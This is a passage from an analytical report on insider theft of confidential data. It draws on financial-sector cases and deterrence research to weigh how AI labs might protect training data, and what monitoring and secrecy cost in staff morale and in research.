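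Managers stole for longer than other staff, 33 months on average against 18, and their median theft was larger, at about $200,000 against $112,000. Slow thefts, those lasting 32 months or more, did modestly more damage, costing about $479,000 on average against about $383,000 for shorter ones. The study's finding that slow thefts also escaped detection for longer is true by definition, because the researchers sorted the cases by how long they lasted.

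Routine or surprise audits uncovered 41% of the 44 cases where the method of detection is known, more than any other method. Non-technical means, such as customers' complaints or colleagues' suspicions, uncovered 39%, and fraud-detection software uncovered only 6%. But thefts that software blocked immediately probably never reached the Secret Service, so the 6% figure is weak evidence of how well the software worked.

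The earlier *Insider Threat Study* (2004), by the U.S. Secret Service and the CERT Coordination Center, found that audit logs helped identify the insider in 74% of 23 incidents in banking and finance. Customers' complaints help only if somebody investigates them, and nobody would complain about a copied grading rubric. At one bank, a temporary worker stole 12 deposit bags containing more than $92,000, and the bank did not investigate until the twelfth customer complained.

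The study offers some support for requiring a second person's approval. Only four insider cases involved another insider as an accomplice, out of the 53 where this is known. In one of the four, two programmers who wanted to work for a competitor had access to different parts of their employer's intellectual property and took it together. But managers also used subordinates who did not know what they were helping with, and a second approver doesn't protect against that if they don't understand the request.

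Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that prosecuted cases may be unusual. Their study, like the studies of known spies, had no comparison group of honest staff.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' newer survey, from 2024, covers 1,921 cases across many industries. The median fraud lasted 12 months, and tips uncovered 43% of the cases. The shorter delay does not prove that detection has improved, because the survey reports a median rather than an average and covers different kinds of firms.

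### Customer data at three financial firms

From 2011 to 2014, Morgan Stanley employee Galen Marsh copied data on about 730,000 customer accounts to a server at his home. Outsiders probably hacked the server, and some of the data appeared online with an offer to sell more. Two internal web portals should have shown employees only the customers they had a business reason to see. According to *Morgan Stanley Failed to Safeguard Customer Data* (2016), a statement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, this restriction had been ineffective for more than ten years. The firm had not tested it and did not monitor how employees used the portals.

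Morgan Stanley already blocked removable drives and web storage sites, as Kennedy and Hall (2016) point out in *Morgan Stanley Hit with $1 Million Fine in SEC Cybersecurity Enforcement Action*. These egress controls did not make up for access rules that nobody had tested. An AI lab could test its own rules with little effort by trying each month to open files from an ordinary account that should not have access to them.

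At Desjardins, a Canadian financial cooperative, restrictions on who could see confidential banking data failed because honest marketing employees with access copied the data to a shared drive that their whole department could open. A colleague without that access moved the data from the drive to his work computer and then copied it to USB keys. This went on for at least 26 months and affected almost 9.7 million people, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Desjardins’ compliance with PIPEDA following a breach of personal information* (2020).

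The employee had passed a security check, signed a confidentiality agreement and confirmed every year that he would follow the code of conduct. Desjardins described him as skilled and high-performing, and many colleagues relied on him. Desjardins' own analysts had warned of a high risk of losing data through USB keys, and the company was partway through installing software to prevent such losses. Staff examined the logs only after someone reported an incident. Police in Laval, near Montreal, discovered the theft during another investigation.

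An AI lab could easily repeat this mistake. A researcher with permission to use the 20,000 virus examples might copy them to a team folder to save colleagues time, and everyone on the team could then open them without breaking any access rule. The lab would have to control the original and also search its shared storage for misplaced copies.

Desjardins used to allow small transfers without approval, but it later began deciding which transfers need approval by how sensitive the data is, not by file size. This change is especially relevant to training data because a size limit would let a one-page rubric through every time. The stolen data also included 3.9 million inactive files, some of them decades old, which could not have been stolen if Desjardins had deleted them.

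The price a thief gets can be tiny compared with the harm. An investment adviser admitted paying $40,000 for lists of Desjardins members, according to media reports that the commissioner cites. Desjardins put its own costs at $108 million, Global News reported.

Criminals bribed overseas customer-support agents to steal data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 11 May 2025, the company received an email from someone claiming to have customer records and internal documents (Dissent, 2025, *Coinbase says hackers bribed staff to steal customer data*). Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million (Fortune, 2025). It later recorded $307 million in expenses, according to a second Fortune report (2025). That is roughly $4,400 for each of about 69,500 affected customers.

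The agents worked for a contractor, TaskUs, which dismissed two employees and closed a unit of 226 people, according to Today's General Counsel's *Coinbase Data Breach Leads to Support Agent's Arrest in India*. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that the dismissals came in January 2025, less than a month after Coinbase discovered the theft, and that the criminals had also approached staff at other outsourcing firms. Police in India arrested a former support agent in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

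Bribery of support agents is the closest match to the risk at an AI company's data suppliers. A bribe that seems large to an agent is small compared with the value of the records, so a company can't rely on pay or loyalty alone. It can also limit how many customer records one agent can open, much as an AI lab can divide its rubrics among contractors.

Some insiders in the study by Cummings and colleagues read account details over the phone or wrote them down by hand. One financial institution responded by banning pencils and paper from its support staff's work area and having supervisors watch from a raised floor. A lab might accept these conditions for its most hazardous data, but few researchers would want to work under them.

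### Trading code and strategies

Like a training recipe, trading software can take years to develop, is immediately useful to a rival, and fits on an ordinary drive. On his last day at Goldman Sachs in June 2009, the programmer Sergey Aleynikov sent more than 500,000 lines of the bank's high-speed trading code to an outside server and tried to hide the transfer. He was leaving for a start-up that planned to build its own trading system. Goldman found the transfer in its records within weeks, and the FBI arrested him on 3 July.

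The sequence closely resembles xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li 16 years later, including a log review after the engineer had left. Goldman was a heavily regulated bank with a large security budget, but it did no better at stopping the copying. Aleynikov said he wanted the open-source parts of the code, and there is no public evidence that the start-up used Goldman's code. A federal appeals court overturned his first conviction in 2012, but New York's highest court upheld a conviction under state law in 2018.

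A trader may be able to take a strategy to a new employer without copying anything. In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, over a secret options strategy. The dispute was mainly about what the traders knew. Jane Street became suspicious partly because its profits from the strategy fell sharply soon after the traders started at Millennium. The firms settled that December, so no court decided whether the traders had misused anything.

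Jane Street could at least see its trades earning less in a market that records the price and time of every purchase. A lab has no comparable measure. If a rival's model improves at biology, the rival may have stolen a rubric, hired better experts or trained for longer. Jane Street's lawsuit also exposed part of its strategy, because a lawyer accidentally revealed in open court that it traded options in India. A lab that sues over a secret training method runs the same risk.

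### Explained-away alerts at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale, was supposed to make low-risk trades. Instead he secretly bet tens of billions of euros on the direction of share prices and entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel the risk. The bank discovered the bets in January 2008 and lost €4.9 billion closing them.

The bank's internal inspectors later counted about 75 alerts on Kerviel's trades since June 2006. Control staff had generally followed their procedures. When they asked Kerviel about an odd trade, he gave an explanation, sometimes backed by a forged email, and they closed the alert without checking further. In late 2007 the Eurex derivatives exchange also questioned his trading, and the bank passed on his explanations.

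The number of alerts is hard to judge without knowing how many alerts honest traders set off, although it looks damning in hindsight. A busy trading desk produces many false positives. The better criticism is that staff accepted the suspect's own word and treated each alert separately. An analyst at an AI company who asks a researcher about a large download should check the answer with someone else, and should be able to see the researcher's earlier alerts. Staff finally exposed the fictitious trades by checking with the bank named as the other party, which did not recognise them. Copying a file involves no other party who could confirm it, so the nearest substitute may be a project manager.

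### The sector's standing controls

Financial firms also apply routine controls to everyone, whether or not an alert has gone off. The evidence for these controls varies a good deal.

**Information barriers** separate departments that should not share secrets. A banker advising on a takeover keeps the files away from the bank's traders, and compliance staff record the name of anyone who has to be told about the deal. US law requires brokers to have policies to prevent misuse of this information. But Massa and Rehman (2008) found that mutual funds bought more shares in companies that had recently borrowed from a bank in the same group, and that these purchases did unusually well. This suggests that information was crossing the barriers.

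**Restricted lists** name securities that staff may not trade because the firm has confidential information about them. The list itself can reveal a coming deal, so firms also keep a secret watch list and check trades against it afterwards. There is little public evidence on how much misconduct either list prevents.

**Pre-approval of personal trades** has better support. Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011) found that executives made considerably less profit from trading their own company's shares when its chief lawyer had to approve the trades. Companies that require approval may also be stricter in other ways, so approval may not explain the whole difference.

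**Recorded communications** have supplied much of the evidence in cases about rigged interest rates and currency prices. Recording is less effective at preventing misconduct, because people can use channels their firm doesn't record. Since 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep records of business that staff conducted on WhatsApp and other private channels.

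**Compulsory leave** can expose fraud because somebody else does the employee's job, and many frauds need daily attention to stay hidden. The US Federal Reserve has advised banks since 1996 to make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks away each year. Kerviel took only four days off in 2007 and told investigators that this alone should have alerted his managers. John Rusnak, who hid losses of $691 million at the US bank Allfirst, kept trading remotely while on holiday, so banks also have to suspend access during leave. The evidence for compulsory leave is mostly anecdotes like these.

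Regulators' fines can be small compared with the damage. Morgan Stanley's $1 million penalty came to less than $1.40 per account. The French banking regulator fined Société Générale €4 million, less than 0.1% of its loss. Regulators may help more by forcing firms to explain what happened. Without the privacy commissioner's investigation, other companies would know much less about how Desjardins lost its data.

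### Bets on AI companies' secrets

AI company staff can now profit from secrets much as a dishonest banker can, by using prediction markets, where people bet on events such as a model's release date. OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information in connection with such markets, according to a February 2026 Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades, and how it identified the person is not public.

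Polymarket, one of the markets involved, records every bet on a public ledger that doesn't name the bettors. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider bets on OpenAI events. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 brand-new accounts bet $309,486 on the right outcome. That is suspicious, but the accounts might belong to one person, or to people who had heard a rumour. Nobody has shown how many of the 77 positions came from insiders.

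GBH (2026) reports that Kalshi, another market, suspended an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast after noticing his "near-perfect trading success" on unlikely outcomes. But a good betting record can also come from luck. If 10,000 people each make three independent bets, each with a one-in-five chance of winning, about 80 of them will win all three (10,000 × 0.2^3), so investigators also have to show that the person had access to the secret.

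Access records are central to a US case against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he opened an internal tool with a "Google Confidential" banner, then placed bets on Google-related markets that earned him about $1.2 million. He had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality policies. The federal commodities regulator filed a civil complaint the same day, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

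An AI company could require staff to disclose their betting accounts and ban bets on its own products. That would protect release dates, but it would do little for training data, because someone who sells a rubric privately does not appear in a market's ledger. The financial controls therefore differ in how well they transfer:

| Control | What it depends on | Likely value for protecting training data |
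|---|---|---|
| Information barriers | Teams that can work separately | High, especially at suppliers that serve competing labs |
| Surprise audits and access tests | A reviewer from outside the team | High |
| Recorded communications | Staff using approved channels | Moderate, mainly for reconstructing a leak |
| Compulsory leave | Misuse that needs regular attention | Low for a single copy, higher for repeated copying or tampering |
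| Restricted lists and pre-approval of trades | Trades that leave a record | Low, except against bets on company secrets |
| Fines and published findings | A regulator with power over the firm | Mostly limited to personal data |

A data supplier that works for several AI labs is in much the same position as a bank advising two rival companies. It could give each lab a separate team, storage system and set of administrators, and record everyone who moves between projects. It could also make experts wait before moving to a competing lab's project, though waiting periods would be expensive where few people have the necessary expertise.

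## Does the risk of being caught deter insiders?

Logs, audits and fingerprints help a company catch people who misuse its data, and may also deter others from trying. Deterrence is better, because by the time a company has traced a leak, it has usually lost control of the data.

### A simple model

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison of costs and benefits. The threat of punishment deters someone if:

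chance of identification and punishment × penalty > gain

All three quantities are the person's own estimates, so fingerprints that would identify nine leakers in ten won't deter someone who thinks they would identify one in a hundred.

Suppose a rival offers an engineer a job on the understanding that the engineer will bring the 20,000 virus examples. The job is worth $3 million more than the current one. If the company finds out and acts, the engineer will lose the new job, some shares and years of future pay, worth $10 million in all. The engineer puts the chance of this at 10%:

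0.10 × $10 million = $1 million

This is less than $3 million, so the theft looks worthwhile. To deter the engineer, the company would have to convince them that the chance of being caught is above 30%.

That chance is the probability of being identified multiplied by the probability of being punished once identified. If the engineer expects the company to identify the thief half the time, and to punish 40% of the thieves it identifies, the engineer would put the overall chance of punishment at 20%. A company that traces leaks well but lets the culprits resign quietly may therefore deter few people.

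The engineer gains only what the data adds to the rival's job offer. If the rival would hire the engineer on the same terms without the data, taking it brings almost nothing, and even a small risk of being caught should deter the theft. Companies that tell recruits to bring no files, and mean it, therefore help protect their competitors' data.

### Certainty and severity

Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to the size of the penalty, although tripling either one has the same effect in the formula. In *Deterrence*, a chapter that restates his 2013 review of the research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

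Some of his evidence comes from sudden changes in the penalty. In Florida, punishments become much harsher at 18, but researchers found hardly any drop in offending at that age. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one such conviction, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, when police in a randomised experiment roughly doubled patrols at high-crime locations, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13%.

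Getting caught still has to lead to something unpleasant to deter people. In another experiment Nagin describes, people paid overdue fines when they faced a short but almost certain stay in jail.

He suggests that certainty matters more partly because much of the penalty is informal. Family and friends disapprove, and the offender loses social and economic standing, whatever sentence a court imposes. This probably applies strongly to AI researchers, since only a few labs do the most advanced work and news of a theft could shut someone out of all of them.

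But most of this evidence is about street crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less. Police patrols probably never did much to expose fraud, so the episode is weak evidence of how office staff would respond to a new audit.

Nagin also thinks that police deter crime mainly by being visible, and that better investigations after a crime probably do little to raise the risk of arrest. A recipient fingerprint is like an investigation because it is useful only after a leak. A warning that the copy is traceable, shown when someone exports a file, is more like a patrol. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that better tracing will deter people unless they are reminded of it when they export a file.

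People also judge risk poorly. *Arrested Development*, a criminology paper, notes that several studies looked for a link between the actual risk of punishment and what people believed it to be, and none found one. Patrols may still work because potential offenders can see them, whereas few people know the local arrest rate.

There is less evidence on the speed of punishment. NSI (2024), a US research firm, ranks speed below certainty and above severity in importance. Nagin points out that researchers have studied speed far less, partly because it is hard to measure.

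### Experiments at work

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) describes an experiment that Nagin and colleagues published in 2002, in call centres where staff collected donations and could report ones that nobody had made. Some workers made fewer false reports when the risk of an audit was higher, but others did not. Those others may have been honest anyway, or willing to cheat whatever the risk.

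Pierce and colleagues studied 392 restaurants in five US chains that installed software to detect common scams, such as charging two customers for the same drink and keeping one payment. Managers got a weekly report naming the waiters involved. The installation team's schedule determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with similar ones still waiting. They also ran the software on older records to measure theft before managers could see it.

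Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%. Waiters may have worked harder to replace their lost income with tips, or they may have been stealing far more than the software could prove. Some could also have switched to scams that the software missed, but that alone would not explain the rise in revenue.

Hardly any of this improvement came from punishment. Most managers were reluctant to fire waiters because training new ones was expensive and they would have had to replace much of their staff. Instead, most announced the system or let word of it spread. Theft fell among waiters who kept their jobs, so the improvement did not depend on replacing thieves with honest people.

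The study of waiters is good evidence that ordinary employees steal less when they know their employer can see it. But identifiable theft averaged only about $7 a week per waiter, and managers heard about it within days. An engineer who copies a dataset steals once, possibly for millions, and the company may not find out for a year. The waiters could also make up the money honestly, which a contractor on a fixed rate cannot do.

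It is also unclear how long such effects last. In the restaurants, theft was down by $7 a week in the first month and $48 a week in the third, although some restaurants had less than three months of data. In *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023) followed staff after their employer began monitoring internet use and found that the effect on personal browsing at work did not last.

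### What employees say in surveys

Most research on security rules relies on questionnaires, and its results are less consistent. In *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. People who were more aware of security policies, training and monitoring expected punishment to be more certain and more severe, and were less inclined to misuse computer systems. But severity mattered more than certainty, the opposite of what Nagin found for crime.

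Findings from other surveys conflict with both. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications from 2000 to 2022. In some, only certainty made a difference, in others only severity, and in several neither did. Two papers by Herath and Rao found that people who expected harsher punishment were less willing to follow the rules, and another study linked monitoring to more computer abuse.

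Of the 53 publications, 49 rely entirely on what people reported about themselves. Many used questions about what respondents intended to do, sometimes in an imaginary situation. Someone planning to steal data has reason to hide it when answering a questionnaire. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who always follow the rules may assume that anyone who breaks them gets caught.

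Combining the surveys does not remove these problems. Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, pooled 35 studies with 10,547 observations. People who expected more certain, severe or swift punishment reported better compliance, and the link was stronger where the misconduct was malicious. This second result is weak evidence about theft, because only one study was clearly about malicious misconduct. That study concerned software piracy, and Trang and Brendel merged it with studies of milder misuse. They also left out the effects of experimental manipulations, which would have been better evidence of cause.

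The restaurant study is more informative about theft than the surveys, even though its setting is further from an AI lab. It recorded what people did, and the timing of the monitoring did not depend on how honest they were.

### Which insiders can a company deter?

The model gives very different answers for different people. The figures below are invented.

| Person | Gain | Penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
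|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist on the staff | $50,000 | $10 million | Over 0.5% |
| Contractor offered a bribe | $5,000 | $10,000 | Over 50% |
| Engineer with a job offer | $3 million | $10 million | Over 30% |
| The same engineer, moving abroad | $3 million | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |

Careless insiders mostly don't weigh the gain against the penalty, so threats do little to deter them. A well-timed prompt may help more. One study in the summary used computer records to compare ways of limiting personal browsing at work. Asking staff to confirm that they wanted to continue worked better than blocking sites or setting quotas. A lab could show a similar prompt when someone tries to copy a labelled file to a team folder.

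**Opportunists** would take data if it looked easy and safe, but they aren't committed to doing it. Deterrence should work best on them, because they have a lot to lose and little to gain. If an opportunist thinks the chance of punishment is 0.2%, raising it to 1% is enough to change the decision. The waiters were probably opportunists. Contractors may be harder to deter, because a bribe can be worth months of their pay and they have less to lose.

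Departing insiders no longer fear dismissal, but they may still fear a lawsuit or losing the new job, as Li reportedly did. Those who believe their work belongs to them don't expect a penalty. An exit interview is a poor time to correct that belief, because the insider may already have copied the files. xAI alleges that Li did so before he resigned. Staff need to hear the ownership rule, and how the company enforces it, well before they decide to leave.

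**Coerced insiders** won't worry much about dismissal if a blackmailer is threatening their family. Harsh penalties can make matters worse, because an employee who has already handed over one file may be too afraid to report the blackmail. A company can offer help, and lenient treatment for people who come forward early.

**Ideological insiders** value publication itself, and some accept punishment for it. Edward Snowden left the United States before the first stories appeared and then revealed his own identity, so a fingerprint that identified him would hardly have deterred him. The risk of being caught may still deter people who want to publish but also want to keep their careers.

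State-directed insiders face almost no penalty if they expect to move to the country they work for before the theft is discovered. Those who plan to stay in their jobs for years, as Hanssen did, have much more to fear.

These predictions come from the model, not from studies comparing the six types. If they are right, deterrence protects least against the insiders who could do the most damage, so a company has to rely on limiting their access instead.

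### Should a company announce its watermarks?

A secret watermark may help catch a thief, but it cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it. In one scenario experiment, people's perception of risk had a significant effect on whether they intended to browse the web at work only after they learned of the monitoring. But telling staff more about a watermark also makes it easier for a dishonest employee to avoid it.

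A sensible middle course is for the company to tell everyone that exported copies carry marks linked to their account and that it logs who opens sensitive files. It should keep secret the keys, where the marks are, and which records are decoys. Fingerprints placed with a secret key allow this, because knowing the general method doesn't reveal the marks.

Even a vague announcement reveals some information. People who learn that copies differ may think of comparing them, and others may switch to taking notes or relying on memory.

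Suppose a company secretly marks a dataset that ten people a year would steal, and can trace eight of them. If it announces the marks and five of the ten are deterred, thefts fall by half, even if the other five are more careful and the company traces only two. If the announcement deters nobody and makes all ten more careful, the company traces four instead of eight and gains nothing. Whether to announce therefore depends mainly on how many of the potential thieves are opportunists who would be deterred.

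A company could also claim to use marks that it doesn't have. This takes no effort at first, but the staff who run its storage would know the claim was false, and others might guess it if nobody could trace a leak.

Real consequences are more convincing. A study of personal browsing at one workplace found that punishing some employees also changed the behaviour of colleagues who had not been punished. The effect was still present when the data ended three months later, though the study had no control group. Companies lose this benefit if they settle every case in silence, so a lab could tell staff how many leaks it has traced and what happened to those responsible, without naming them.

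Announcing that decoys exist may discourage people from browsing files out of curiosity. It may also make honest researchers nervous about opening unfamiliar files they need, so the company should promise to respond to an accidental click with a question rather than an accusation.

The call-centre and restaurant studies tested audits and reports to managers, so they are only indirect evidence about watermarks and decoys. A lab could test more directly whether watermarks and decoys deter misuse by announcing them to different teams at different times, as the restaurant chains did with their software. But leaks are too rare to be a good measure. In a lab with 10,000 staff and one leak a year per 2,000, each half of the staff would cause 2.5 leaks a year on average. If an announcement to one half cut its average to 1.25, that half would still have at least as many leaks as the other in about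 one year out of three. Blocked transfers and attempts to open other projects' files are more common, so a lab could get an answer much sooner by counting those.

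## What do secrecy and monitoring cost in morale and research?

A company that monitors its staff to deter a few thieves also has to monitor everyone else, and compartmentalizing data keeps it from honest researchers who could have used it. Social scientists have measured the harm from both practices, but mostly in ordinary workplaces, laboratory games and wartime science. Evidence from AI companies is largely anecdotal.

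### How employees react to monitoring

Most research on workplace monitoring is about software that measures how much people work, not software that looks for theft. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*. The version they published in 2023, which covers 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed, whatever form the monitoring took.

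*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples and found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, which includes theft and slacking. If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a random monitored employee was more stressed than a random unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring and stress were unrelated.

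These effects are small, and the two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their findings don't independently confirm each other. The correlations also don't establish causation, because employers may monitor most closely where staff already misbehave.

In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel and colleagues argue that monitoring causes misconduct. They surveyed more than 100 American employees, and those who were monitored reported more rule-breaking, such as stealing equipment and deliberately working slowly. They then gave 200 other employees a series of tasks and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more when they had the chance. Monitored employees also tended to hold the person in charge of the surveillance, rather than themselves, responsible for their behaviour.

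The experiment is better evidence of cause than the survey, but its participants had little to lose by cheating on a researcher's task. In the restaurant study, by contrast, monitoring reduced theft, perhaps because the software checked for specific scams. General surveillance may annoy people without making them expect to be caught.

Being watched can also stop people from improving how they work. Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile-phone factory in China for *The Transparency Paradox* (2012). His assistants took jobs on the production lines and found that workers had invented faster methods, which they hid whenever a manager came near. Bernstein then put curtains around a few randomly chosen lines, and their output rose by 10 to 15%. The company could still measure output without watching the workers, because it counted the finished phones.

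Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) tested the effect of distrust in a laboratory game. One player gets 120 points and decides how many to give to a second player, who receives double that amount. Before the decision, the second player can either force the first to give a minimum amount or trust them to choose freely. With a minimum of 10, first players gave about 23 points on average when trusted and 17.5 when controlled. With a minimum of 5, they gave about 25 when trusted and 12 when controlled.

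In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the game with 476 people. Control again made players less generous, but usually not by enough to make control a bad choice. Payoffs in the game also depend on average generosity, whereas a security team worries about the worst person in the group. A rule that makes 49 researchers slightly less helpful may still be worth having if it stops one other researcher from stealing.

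Only the restaurant study tested a system meant to catch thieves. The others are about productivity or general control, so they are better evidence about morale than about whether security monitoring works.

Heavy monitoring may also make it harder to hire people. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton, who found that candidates may be less likely to accept a job at a company described as monitoring its staff heavily. The usual justifications for monitoring did not make such a company seem more ethical. This could be one of the larger drawbacks for AI labs, because leading researchers can often choose between several of them. However, people may react differently to a real offer than to a description.

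### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta launched the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded how employees used their computers in order to train AI agents to do office tasks. The programme collected much the same records as some monitoring software does, though it was not a security measure. It shows what can happen to such records.

Meta ran the software on the computers of its staff in the United States. It captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that these apps included Gmail. When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that nobody could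 on a work laptop. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

European law kept Meta from installing the software on computers in Europe. But Meta acknowledged in May that it could still capture messages from staff in the EU, according to Devdiscourse's *Meta's MCI Initiative Sparks Privacy Concerns and Employee Outcry* (2026). The software presumably records these messages when they appear on an American colleague's screen.

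Staff organised against the programme within weeks. In their *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, they said that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review and that executives could opt out. They also warned that the software would inevitably collect medical and other personal information, which might leak. More than 1,800 people eventually signed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

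Only about 2% of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees signed the petition, but that is a poor measure of how many objected, because the petition listed names and job titles and Meta was about to lay off a tenth of its staff.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the programme by telling staff that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things". In early June, the company let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026).

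On 22 June, Meta suspended the programme because anyone in the company could read the data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* cites an internal notice saying that 45,000 database tables were open. The tables held employees' prompts to AI tools, private conversations and performance data. One employee reported finding personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. Bosworth admitted to staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review.

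Meta's CTO later said a researcher working with the data had put a processed version in the wrong place, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. He said that only a handful of people could access the original and that Meta did not suspect foul play. Honest marketing staff at Desjardins had made much the same mistake.

Bosworth also said that Meta had widened the opt-outs because the programme had gathered too many similar examples, and a model learns more from varied ones. The memo announcing the changes came after staff complained, so this may not be the whole reason. If he is right about the data, though, Meta gained little by making everyone take part.

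In July, 26 employees sued Meta over the layoffs. They allege that it chose whom to dismiss partly by using keystroke and activity data, and that the cuts fell disproportionately on people who had taken medical or family leave (CBS News, *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, 2026). Meta says that people make its workforce decisions (Tilo, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, 2026). A judge indicated that he would not immediately block most of the 26 layoffs but would look more closely at those of four people on work visas (Law360, *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*).

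The allegation is unproven, and it is unclear whether the activity data came from the Model Capability Initiative. But employees cannot easily check whether their employer keeps its promises about how it uses such records, so even a company that does may face this suspicion.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

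It is hard to say how much the recording hurt morale, because Meta was also cutting 8,000 jobs. One employee told the BBC they had never seen morale so bad (*Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears*), and Bosworth called it "probably one of the worst it's ever been".

Monitoring poses a clearer risk to the data. Records of what staff type and read are themselves sensitive training data, because they are personal and a company can train a model on them. They can also contain the material that a security team wants to protect. If the 15 people working on the virus examples each view 40 a day, software that saves one screenshot of each example they view makes 600 copies a day. The dataset's access rules may not cover the place where those copies are stored.

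### What secrecy does to research

The harm from secrecy is harder to measure than the harm from monitoring, because nobody records the discoveries that researchers failed to make. The economist Daniel Gross partly solved this problem by studying wartime patents. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

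Gross found that secrecy orders restricted the commercial use of the secret inventions and reduced later inventions that built on them. Companies that received orders also moved their inventive work into other fields. But the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, as the government intended.

These results apply only loosely to AI labs. The orders stopped inventors from telling outsiders, whereas a lab's compartments separate colleagues within the same company. Officials also chose the inventions that mattered most for the war, so Gross had to find comparable inventions that they had not ordered kept secret.

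The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public Human Genome Project did. It sold access to its data and restricted what users could do with it. These restrictions lasted until the public project sequenced the same genes, at most about two years later. Heidi Williams (2013) estimated that they reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%, and the effect continued after the restrictions ended.

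Scientists could still get Celera's data, but they had to accept its terms or pay, and this apparently led some of them to study other genes. A researcher who has to fill in a form to see a colleague's dataset may also choose an easier project. The effect is probably smaller inside one company, since colleagues don't have to negotiate a licence and a manager can tell them to share.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build an atomic bomb, wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. Edward Condon, associate director of the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely because of the security rules. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, persuaded Groves to let the laboratory's scientists discuss the whole problem at a regular colloquium.

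The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what they were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they finished nine in three months, which is nine times the rate. Feynman thought they invented better procedures once they understood the goal. This is an anecdote, and the technicians would have become faster with practice anyway.

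He also described a plant in Tennessee where secrecy had kept the staff purifying uranium from learning that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction.

Openness also carried risks at Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Stricter limits on what each scientist could see might not have helped much, because Fuchs himself worked on the part of the design he disclosed.

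According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later took part in the attacks, had a US visa, but it did not have him put on a watchlist until August 2001. FBI headquarters then refused to let an agent from a criminal investigation join the search for him, because officials misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence.

The Commission could not know whether better sharing would have prevented the attacks. It argued more generally that officials classify more than they should because agencies punish staff for disclosing too much but not for keeping too much secret. A lab's security team has a similar incentive, because it gets the blame for a leak but not for an experiment that its restrictions delay by a month.

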